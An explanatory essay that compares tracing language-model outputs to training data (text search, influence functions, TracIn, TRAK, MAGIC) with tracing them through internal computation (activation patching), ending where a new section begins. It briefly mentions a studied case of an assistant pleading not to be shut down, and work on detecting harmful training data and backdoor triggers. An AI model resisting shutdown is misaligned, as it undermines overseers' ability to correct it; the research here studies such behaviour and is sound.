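# Data provenance and computational provenance in explaining the outputs of AI models

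## Two questions about one output: what it was learned from and how it was computed

A language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process sets by making small corrections on many examples of text. There are therefore two ways to explain why a model produced a particular output. One is to find the output's data provenance, the training examples that led the model to produce it. The other is to find its computational provenance, the internal steps by which the trained model turned the input into that output.

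Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". An account of data provenance might identify encyclopedia articles and quiz pages in the training text and estimate how much each contributed to the answer. An account of computational provenance might show where the model combined information from the words "capital" and "Australia", and which components then raised the score of "Canberra". Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, can use both to find out which training data led to a bad behaviour and what the model is doing when the behaviour appears.

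*Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) uses the term "computational provenance" more narrowly, to mean evidence in the generated text itself about the model's internal state.

### Weights, activations and training

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Each layer reads these lists and adds to them. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with each input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed once training has ended.

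A layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text: for each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and to each earlier one, and brings over a mixture in those proportions. The multi-layer perceptron transforms the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the activations after layer ℓ as a running total:

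h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the initial representation of the text, and Attn_k and MLP_k are what the attention heads and the perceptron of layer k add to it. Because these contributions are summed, a researcher can examine what each component added, although each component's output also depends on the total it receives from earlier ones. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every possible next token, and the program picks a token, usually with some randomness.

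Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look for features, which are directions in activation space that represent something a person can name, such as the colour blue. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition that strengthening or weakening the feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation.

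Training begins with random weights. The model predicts the next token in a piece of training text, and a formula computes the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss records, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program then moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. For one training example z, the update is

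new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss on z

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step averages over a batch of examples. The gradient depends on the current weights as well as on z, so the same example can have a different effect early and late in training. The finished model also holds no separate record of z. The example leaves only a shift in numbers that every other example shifts too, and this makes data provenance hard to recover afterwards.

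### From data to weights, and from weights to output

Training a model and running it are separate events, and each can take the form of a function:

weights = training procedure(data, random seed)

output = model(input, weights, sampling noise)

The training procedure covers the developers' choices other than the data, such as the size of the network and the learning rate. The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator. For transformers such as BERT, an early language model, *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) lists what varies with the seed: the initial weights, the order of the training data, the scheduling of work on the graphics processors, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With an older method such as logistic regression, the seed hardly matters and the training set determines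 the result.

Neural networks trained on the same data can differ a great deal. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight models on one collection of web text, varying only the initial weights and the data order. Five of them ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Because all eight used the same text, nobody could have worked out which model they had from a full description of the data.

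The data appear in the equation for the weights and nowhere in the equation for the output. In the language of probability, the weights screen off the data:

P(output | input, weights, data) = P(output | input, weights)

Someone who has the weights and the input learns nothing more about the output from knowing the training data. If two companies trained on different text but ended up with exactly the same weights, their models would respond the same way to every prompt, apart from sampling noise.

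The training data are still a cause of the output. Deleting some documents and retraining may well change the answer, but only by changing the weights, so a complete account of the computation need not mention the data. A developer who removed one group of documents at a time and retrained could learn which groups the answer "Canberra" depends on, but would still know nothing about the steps that lead from the question to the answer. Documents that a system looks up and pastes into the prompt are part of the input, even if the training data contained a copy, so their effect during the run belongs to the computation.

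An input and its answer also don't identify the computation between them. Belay built small networks whose arithmetic had to pass through two intermediate numbers. On one input, a network computed 4, then 5, and answered 5. Belay ran the same input again and replaced the 4 with 12. The next number became 13, but the answer was still 5 because the last step keeps only the remainder after division by 8.

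### Earlier versions of the distinction

The philosopher Fred Dretske similarly distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A triggering cause comes just before an effect and sets it off, while a structuring cause is responsible for the trigger having that effect. In the computer example in Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) uses a thermostat. A drop below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater, but the drop turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because of how someone wired the system earlier. In a language model, the prompt is the trigger and training is the structuring cause. Computational provenance fits neither label exactly, since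 it describes how the trigger produces its effect in a system that already has its structure.

Ludwig also raises an objection that comes close to screening off. Dretske held that a person's reasons explain actions as structuring causes do, which would make every such explanation partly a claim about the person's learning history. Ludwig replies that if we were convinced someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still readily explain that person's actions by citing reasons. Ludwig offers this as an intuition and rests the main case against Dretske on other arguments. The corresponding point about models is firmer, because a copied file of weights computes exactly what the original does, whatever the copy's history. The historical question remains, since one could still ask how the five-minute-old person came to have those reasons.

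Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate "why did a model do X on Y input" from "why did the model develop this behavior?" They grant that answers to the first question are useful, for example to companies that must show compliance, but regard them as scientifically limited. They argue that an explanation of the training process can apply to any model the process produces, while an explanation of one finished model covers only one set of weights. That ranking is fair for a general science of training, but not for an investigator checking a single deployed model, who needs to understand only that model's weights.

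Biderman and colleagues point out that the question about data is also ambiguous. Some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again. Others hold the actual training run fixed and estimate how each example affected that particular model. In the equations above, the retraining methods let the seed vary and the others keep it fixed, so the two can give different answers about the same document.

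### Why neither account settles the other

Modular addition became the standard example of one training set producing different algorithms. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock face, where 10 plus 3 makes 1. While studying grokking, the delayed jump from memorized answers to a general rule, Neel Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered a small transformer that learned this task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks, trained on remainders after division by 59, could solve it in another way.

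In both of their algorithms the network places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates, and gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between successive numbers. The score is highest when c is the right answer. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite slices, the average falls on. That takes absolute values and no multiplication. The resulting score has an extra factor:

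|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor shrinks towards zero when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre, where the slices meet. Networks made up for this by using several circles at once. In one pizza network, accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues also used the factor to test which solution a network had learned. The score of the correct answer should depend on the difference between the inputs in a pizza network, but not in a clock network. On a scale from 0 (strong dependence) to 1 (none), they measured 0.17 for a network whose attention treats all tokens equally and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer. When they varied the strength of attention between those extremes, the pizza solution dominated below a threshold and the clock solution above it, and both reached perfect accuracy.

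Later work has considerably weakened this example. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that includes the correct one, and neurons of different frequencies respond to different groups, which overlap only at the correct answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) examines a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the activations entering the first layer of neurons formed the same flat disc, a shape that was supposed to distinguish pizza networks. The dependence on the difference between the inputs also appeared in the clock network. The paper concludes that the clock circuit is possible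 in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

Part of the dispute is about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of points, which one programmer may implement with a linked list and another with a queue. Two models can share an algorithm in that sense and still differ in detail. But the clock and pizza examples no longer support the claim that the same data yield different algorithms.

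Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) provide a better case in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers, keeping the training data and its order fixed and changing only the initial weights. All the networks learned to sort lists of that length. When the researchers removed the attention in the second layer, almost all the networks either still sorted perfectly or fell to nearly zero accuracy. In the baseline setting, 26 of 100 networks needed both layers. Starting the second layer with slightly larger weights (a scale of 0.013, compared with 0.01 for the first) raised that share to 100%, and starting the first layer at 0.012 instead lowered it to zero.

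The two kinds of network also behaved differently. Networks that needed both layers, unlike the single-stage networks, could sort lists longer than any in training. Longer lists drawn from the same range have numbers closer together, and the single-stage networks failed on runs of consecutive numbers even at the length they had trained on. Such runs are so rare in random lists of 16 that ordinary tests did not reveal the fault. On a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks had the advantage, so using both layers is not better in general.

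The objection to clock and pizza does not apply to this evidence, which rests on the effects of removing a component and on the networks' different answers to the same long lists. Even with a complete record of the training examples, an investigator could not tell which of the two algorithms a given network had learned. The networks are tiny, though, and Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether larger models trained on natural data differ in the same way.

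Training on different data can also produce the same mechanism. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on modular addition with many different divisors, prime and composite, each of which gives a different addition table and so a different training set. The number of frequencies in the networks grew with the logarithm of the divisor, as their theory predicts, and the same description of the neurons fitted throughout. They argue that this description also agrees with circuits other researchers found in networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a list), but they leave the general claim as a conjecture. In language models, induction heads are attention heads that help continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They can also form from quite different training data, so finding one in a model does not show which documents produced it.

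## Tracing an output to its training data

The most direct way to learn whether a document contributed to an answer is to retrain the model without that document and compare the two models. This takes one training run per document, and a single run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Researchers therefore use methods that need less computation, known together as training-data attribution, to score training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour. The method that needs the least computation only searches the training text for the model's own words. The others estimate the result of retraining and differ mainly in how much of the training process they repeat.

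### Searching for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for OLMo, its family of language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that highlights the passages of an OLMo response that occur word for word in those data and displays documents that contain them. For the OLMo model with 32 billion weights, the system searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

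A suffix array makes such a search fast. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. For "banana", the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. To look up "anab", the program finds where that string would fall in the list, which is between "ana" and "anana". The suffix that shares the longest beginning with the search string is always next to that place, so the program only has to check the two neighbours to find that "ana" is the longest beginning of "anab" that occurs in "banana". The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. OLMoTrace runs one lookup from each position in the response, all in parallel.

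The system keeps the maximal matching spans from these lookups. Each span must appear verbatim in the training data, begin and end at word boundaries, and not cross a full stop or line break. It also cannot lie inside a longer span that meets these conditions. To avoid cluttering the screen, the system keeps only about one span for every twenty tokens of the response, choosing those whose tokens are jointly the least common. It then fetches up to ten documents for each span and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores to documents sharing rare words with the prompt and response. In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per response.

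A match shows that the words were in the training data, which can help a user check a claim. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, for example, a user could open the web page that contains the phrase and judge its reliability. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. If a phrase occurs in hundreds of documents, the model would probably have produced it even if any one of them had been missing.

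Matches can also fall in the less interesting parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions and found that 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision.

 A decision takes only a few words, so its small share is partly a matter of length.

A missing match is equally hard to interpret. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. It scored lower because each renamed item splits a long match into short pieces that many documents share. For a one-word answer such as "Canberra",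 a text search returns a huge number of documents with no way to choose among them.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

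The derivation starts from a model whose weights θ minimise the average loss over N training examples. Suppose that one example z receives a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises

average loss(θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and it must still be zero after the weights have moved to the new minimum. The extra term adds ε∇L(z) to the gradient. Moving the weights by a small amount Δ changes the gradient of the average loss by HΔ, where H, the Hessian, is a matrix that records the curvature of the loss: for every pair of weights, how the slope along one changes as the other moves. The two changes have to cancel:

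HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, and so Δ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

Let f be the quantity to explain, for example the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Canberra". For a small Δ, f changes by ∇f · Δ, and dividing by ε gives the score:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The training gradient on the right gives the direction in which z pushes the weights. The inverse curvature turns that push into a movement, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply, because moving the weights there would quickly raise the loss on other examples. The test gradient on the left converts this movement into a change in the output. Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to adding a second copy of z, and −1/N to removing it. A program can compute ∇f · H⁻¹ once for an output and multiply it by the gradient of each training example, so the method takes much less computation than retraining.

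### A worked example with three points

A model with one weight shows how good the estimate is. Take the line y = wx and fit it by least squares to the points (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The best weight is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

w = (2 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 24/14 = 1.714

At x = 2 the model therefore predicts 3.43. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature summed over the three points is 14. The third point's gradient is 3 × (5.143 − 6) = −2.571, so the influence estimate of the change in w from removing it is −2.571/14 = −0.184, which gives w = 1.531. Refitting the line to the other two points gives w = 6/5 = 1.2. The table lists the same comparison for all three points.

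| Point removed | w, estimated | w, refitted | Prediction at x = 2, estimated | Prediction at x = 2, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.694 | 1.692 | 3.39 | 3.38 |
| (2, 2) | 1.918 | 2.000 | 3.84 | 4.00 |
| (3, 6) | 1.531 | 1.200 | 3.06 | 2.40 |

The estimate for the third point has the right sign but is only about a third of the true change. The formula divides by the old curvature of 14, but 9 of those 14 units came from the third point and disappear when it is removed. Dividing the same gradient by the remaining 5 gives the true change, −0.514. Statisticians call the fraction 9/14 the point's leverage, and in least squares the true change equals the estimate divided by one minus the leverage. The first point has a leverage of only 1/14, so its estimate is almost exact.

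The error also changes which point looks most important. The estimated change in the prediction is 0.41 for removing the second point and 0.37 for removing the third, but refitting gives changes of 0.57 and 1.03, so the third matters most. In a training set of billions of documents, a single document usually contributes a tiny share of the curvature, so the error should be small for ordinary text. It can be large for an unusual document, or when someone removes a large group of documents at once.

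### Approximating the curvature

For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so it is too large to store, let alone invert. The theory also fails because a large network can usually fit its data equally well with many settings of its weights, so the loss is flat in some directions and H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the loss may still curve downwards.

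Practitioners therefore replace H with G + λI, the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. G keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the weights. The curvature in G is never negative, so adding a positive amount λ in every direction guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. In the three-point example, the prediction is linear in the weight, so G equals H, but damping with λ = 14 would still halve every estimate.

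Juhan Bae and colleagues worked out what this modified formula measures in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). Their answer is the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished weights θₛ, converged or not, and looks for the weights θ that minimise

average of D(outputs at θ, outputs at θₛ) + ε × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖²

D is the Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new outputs exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old ones. For the squared-error loss used above, it is simply half the squared difference between the outputs. The first term thus penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training set, and the last penalises changes to its weights. When ε is zero, the finished weights are already the best solution, so the derivation goes through as before and yields

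−∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

*Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that this is the exact influence for the new problem and not an approximation to it.

The original question, however, was how the model would have turned out if z had counted for more or less throughout training. The proximal version addresses the more modest question of how the finished model would shift if it had to fit z slightly better while keeping its other predictions nearly fixed. Grosse and colleagues expect this version to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a circuit. A document that helped start such a change early on might therefore get a low score at the end.

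G is as large as H, so its inverse also needs an approximation. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, treats each layer separately and assumes that the activations entering a layer are statistically independent of the gradients flowing back to it. The layer's curvature then splits into two small matrices, one for the activations and one for the gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a program stores 2 million numbers instead of a trillion and can invert the two matrices separately. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the directions K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one.

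Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC's estimates with the proximal response on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC agreed with the proximal response about as well as LiSSA, an older method that makes repeated small corrections to its estimate, and took far less time when there were several outputs to explain. Both methods agreed with it better than a plain product of the two gradients, which ignores curvature. These results support using EK-FAC to approximate the proximal response, but they don't show how well the proximal response matches real retraining.

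The remaining computation is the gradient of every candidate training sequence, which for a full training set would take as much computation as training the model. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this. In one, they first used a word-overlap filter to cut the candidates to 10,000 per output, which could discard documents that were related in meaning but used other words. In the other, they compressed the gradients for many outputs to fit them in memory together, then computed each training gradient only once for all of them. With this method they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what OLMoTrace searches.

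The traced outputs included an assistant's plea not to be shut down and its advice against trading a little harmlessness for more helpfulness. For the advice, the top-ranked training sequence in the smallest model shared the phrase "race to the bottom" with the response but came from a discussion of parody. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a passage about designing a cleaning robot that avoids damaging its surroundings. It shared little wording with the response, so a search for identical text would have missed it.

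The scores were also spread over many sequences. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole response by e, about 2.7. For the eight outputs plotted, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the output. A short list of top documents therefore covers only part of the data provenance of a typical response.

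### TracIn, datamodels and TRAK

TracIn avoids the curvature matrix by following the training run itself. When the training program takes a step on example z, the loss on a test example falls by approximately the learning rate times the product of the two gradients. Adding this up over saved checkpoints gives the version that Barez and colleagues present:

TracIn score of z = Σ η × ∇L(test) · ∇L(z), summed over the checkpoints

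A positive score means that training on z reduced the test loss. The score can depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints, as the three points above show. Suppose that training starts at w = 0 and that we measure each point's push on the prediction at x = 2, leaving out the learning rate. At the start, the pushes are 4, 8 and 36, all upwards. At the end, when w = 1.714, they are 0.57, −5.71 and 5.14, which cancel. The second point raises the prediction early in training and lowers it later, so a sum over only a few checkpoints could give its contribution the wrong sign.

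Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, rely on retraining. The researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each and records the output of interest. A linear regression then predicts that output from which examples were present:

output ≈ β₀ + β₁ × (1 if example 1 is present) + β₂ × (1 if example 2 is present) + …

Each coefficient is the score of one example. Fitting the line to each pair of the three points gives predictions of 2.40, 4.00 and 3.38 at x = 2. With β₀ set to zero, the coefficients are 1.51, 0.89 and 2.49, so the third point correctly ranks as the one that raises the prediction most. The calculation uses no gradients or curvature, but a real datamodel may need a very large number of training runs.

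*TRAK* (2023) reduces that number to a handful. For each trained model, the method computes the gradient of the model's output on every example and multiplies it by a random matrix, which shortens it from millions of numbers or more to a manageable list φ. It then treats the network as a linear model with these lists as inputs, a case in which statisticians have a formula for the effect of leaving one example out:

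score of z = φ(test) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φ(z) × (1 − p)

Φ stacks every training example's list, and p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer for z, so an example the model already fits well gets little credit. The formula has the same form as an influence function, with ΦᵀΦ as a much smaller curvature matrix. The final score averages over several models to reduce the noise from training. Barez and colleagues report that TRAK's quality is comparable to that of datamodels, with far less computation.

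### Checking a score

An attribution method can score training documents correctly and still fail a test of whether its top-ranked documents look relevant. In one test in *TRAK*'s evaluation, roughly, researchers fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on a set of abstracts, picked out facts it could state only after this training, and looked for the abstracts responsible. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points to research in which influential examples supported a fact without stating it, by strengthening associations with the people, places or relations involved.

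Counterfactual retraining tests whether particular training examples caused an output by removing or altering them, training the model again and measuring the change. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation this requires by repeating only a portion of training. They select test questions on which the model shows some behaviour at a given checkpoint, find matching documents among those used in training since the previous checkpoint, edit them, and resume training from that earlier checkpoint on the edited text. For example, to test whether a model learned the capital of France from documents that mention both "France" and "Paris", one can edit those documents so that the two names no longer appear together. In experiments on factual knowledge and gender bias, they found that documents selected by shared terms or by search engines did not fully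 explain the models' behaviour, which directly supports Liu and colleagues' warning about matches.

Researchers test a whole set of scores by comparing them with many retrained models. They draw random subsets of the data, retrain on each, and record the true output. They also predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The rank correlation between the predicted and true outputs is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and around 0 if they are no better than chance. It depends only on order, so errors of scale don't lower it. In the three-point example, the estimated and true changes from removing one point have the same order, so the rank correlation is 1 even though one estimate is almost three times too small.

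Scores that work well for single documents may not predict the effect of a group. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed several things, including common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text, and scoring individual tokens worked much better. Matlin and colleagues also note that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data mixture are different interventions, so an estimate for one does not apply to the others.

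### An average retraining or this particular run

Because the random seed also changes the model, researchers who average over many retrainings learn what a document does to a typical model trained on those data, but not what one existing model owes to it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two questions by splitting the expected error of a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

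Better attribution can reduce only the first part. The second comes from the random seed, so no function of the data can predict it. But if the seed and the data order are fixed, the second part is zero, and a document's effect on that run has an exact value.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes this effect almost exactly. With everything else fixed, the output depends only on how much weight each training example has. MAGIC applies the chain rule backwards through every update of the training run to get the derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight. Subtracting the derivatives for some examples from the original output then predicts the result of removing those examples. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of a small image classifier's training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true results, compared with 0.25 for existing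 methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods because some, such as TRAK, average over several models and so are designed to answer the other question.

The method requires the original data, their order, the initial weights and the training code, which outsiders rarely have. Training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, but developers can often modify them to be. Each output also needs its own pass back through training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by recovering the derivatives for many outputs at once. The tests removed random examples, so they provide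 less evidence about deliberately removing the most influential ones, where the straight-line estimate is more likely to be inaccurate.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the variation between training runs as part of what needs explaining. Training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible models, and removing an example can change its spread as well as its average. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A method that looks only at averages would rank the second point low. The researchers also used their method to find images of handwritten digits that affected the variance but barely changed the mean, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

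To estimate these effects without retraining, they use unrolled differentiation, which keeps a running record r of how the current weights would differ if z had counted for less. At every training step the record changes according to

new r = (I − η × batch curvature) × old r + (η/B) × ∇L(z)

where the last term appears only if the current batch of B examples contains z. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of this procedure when training lasts long enough, even if the loss has many minima. This gives influence functions a better justification than the original derivation, which assumed a single minimum.

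A developer deciding whether to include a document in the next training run needs to know its average effect across runs, and perhaps its effect on the variation between them. An investigator asking why a deployed model gave a harmful answer needs to know how the training data affected the particular run that produced that model. Datamodels and TRAK estimate average effects, while TracIn and MAGIC estimate effects in a particular run. A developer can also estimate the average by applying a precise single-run method to several seeds and averaging the results.

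### Failures on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the most discouraging results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They then compared three gradient-based scores (LiSSA, a faster approximation called DataInf, and the plain product of gradients) with RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar their activations are to those for the test example.

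In one experiment, researchers mixed harmful instructions with harmless ones in the training data and checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful response was itself harmful. When half the data were harmful, the gradient-based scores succeeded on Llama 2 in at least 92.5% of cases. When only 8% were harmful, they succeeded in 0.1% to 7.3% of cases, which is worse than picking at random, while RepSim succeeded in 97.7%. The below-chance results suggest that something unrelated to the response determined the ranking, perhaps a few harmless examples with very large gradients. RepSim also had a weakness on Mistral, where its top-ranked example was harmful 96% of the time but only 16.1% of the harmful examples appeared near the top of its list.

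Results on other tasks varied. All the methods found arithmetic problems of the same type with at least 94% accuracy. On Llama 2, the gradient-based scores found sentences expressing the same emotion with 27% to 33% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for RepSim. The gradient-based scores also did poorly at finding planted examples when the data contained several backdoor triggers.

Part of this evidence depends on what counts as a right answer. The case is strong for the harmful data. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after training on harmless examples alone and about 90% after training on the mixture, so the harmful examples, as a group, caused the change. In the emotion task, Li and colleagues assumed that examples of the same class would be the most influential. They did fine-tune new models on the examples that each method selected, and RepSim's selections gave better models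 on two of three tasks. This shows that RepSim's selections are useful for training, but not that they caused the original output.

The first of Li and colleagues' three explanations is approximation error. They argue that the curvature matrix in LoRA fine-tuning is close to zero in most directions, so the damping term dominates and the score reduces to a plain product of gradients. In support of this, LiSSA and the plain product gave nearly identical results in most tests. But the argument holds only if the damping also outweighs the curvature in the remaining directions, where the training gradients lie. A smaller λ or a better approximation might therefore have helped.

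A second explanation is that nobody can be sure when fine-tuning has converged. The gradient-based scores had low accuracy that varied from checkpoint to checkpoint, while RepSim's accuracy stayed high.

Li and colleagues' third explanation, which they regard as the most fundamental, is that changes in weights do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data both moved Llama 2's weights by a distance of 0.13, yet compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and by 90.71 with the harmful data. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an influence score multiplies the movement by the test gradient, so two movements of equal length can have very different scores. A narrower version does hold, because the score concerns the probability of one particular response, which may be a poor proxy for whether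 the model complies at all.

Better curvature estimates would address the first explanation, that the existing estimates are poor. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) introduced ASTRA, which combines EK-FAC with LiSSA's repeated corrections. On its own, LiSSA must take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it progresses slowly along the flat ones. ASTRA uses the EK-FAC estimate to even out the directions before each step. According to Barez and colleagues, this gives more accurate results with less tuning. But Grosse and colleagues had found LiSSA about as accurate as EK-FAC when they measured both against the proximal response, so poor curvature estimates may not account for all the failures in Li and colleagues' tests. ASTRA alone also does not address unfinished training, so the ASTRA paper uses unrolled differentiation for that.

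MAGIC's result on Gemma-2B is a stronger reply because it also concerns a fine-tuned language model. It shows that a gradient-based score can predict the effect of removing data almost perfectly when the derivative is taken through the whole training run. However, Ilyas and Engstrom predicted how much the loss would change after random deletions, whereas Li and colleagues looked for the few examples behind a specific harmful response. The second task is closer to what someone investigating a misbehaving model needs to do.

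## Tracing an output through the model's computation

Influence scores don't show how the trained model got from the prompt to the answer. To find out, researchers examine the model's activations, usually by changing some of them and running the model again. This requires access to the weights but not to the training data.

### Activation patching

An investigation usually starts with a behaviour narrow enough to measure and a contrast prompt, which differs as little as possible from the original but leads to a different answer. For the question about the capital of Australia, the contrast could be the same question about Austria. The researcher also needs a number to track, such as the model's score for "Canberra" minus its score for "Vienna". Since the prompts differ in only one word, that word causes any difference in the number, and the researcher then looks for the components that carry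 its effect to the output.

Activation patching tests one component at a time. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the contrast prompt again with one component's activation overwritten by the saved one from the original prompt. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the score is 4 on the original ("clean") prompt, −1 on the contrast ("corrupted") prompt, and 3 on the contrast prompt after patching one attention head. The head then restores this share of the effect:

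(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 80%

Repeating this for every component gives a ranked list of candidates. A large model has too many components to test each one in a separate run, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. This is the same kind of linear approximation used in influence functions to estimate the effects of training examples.

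The shares of the score that different components restore need not add up to 100%. Another head might restore 70% by itself, so the 80% doesn't measure how much of the computation this head performs. A component may also restore the score just by passing information along. Patching everything at the word "Australia" after the first layer would restore nearly the whole effect, because it amounts to changing the question. Comparing Australia with Austria would also miss components that detect a question about capitals, since they behave the same in both cases. Finding them requires a different contrast, such as a question about Australia's currency.

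In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) similarly swapped features instead of whole components in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The researchers used a contrast prompt about Oakland to find the model's features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. These results are good evidence that the model identified the state on the way to its answer. Some swaps to places other than US states needed a stronger intervention, and the stronger the intervention, the less the result reveals about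 an ordinary run.

### Testing a whole circuit

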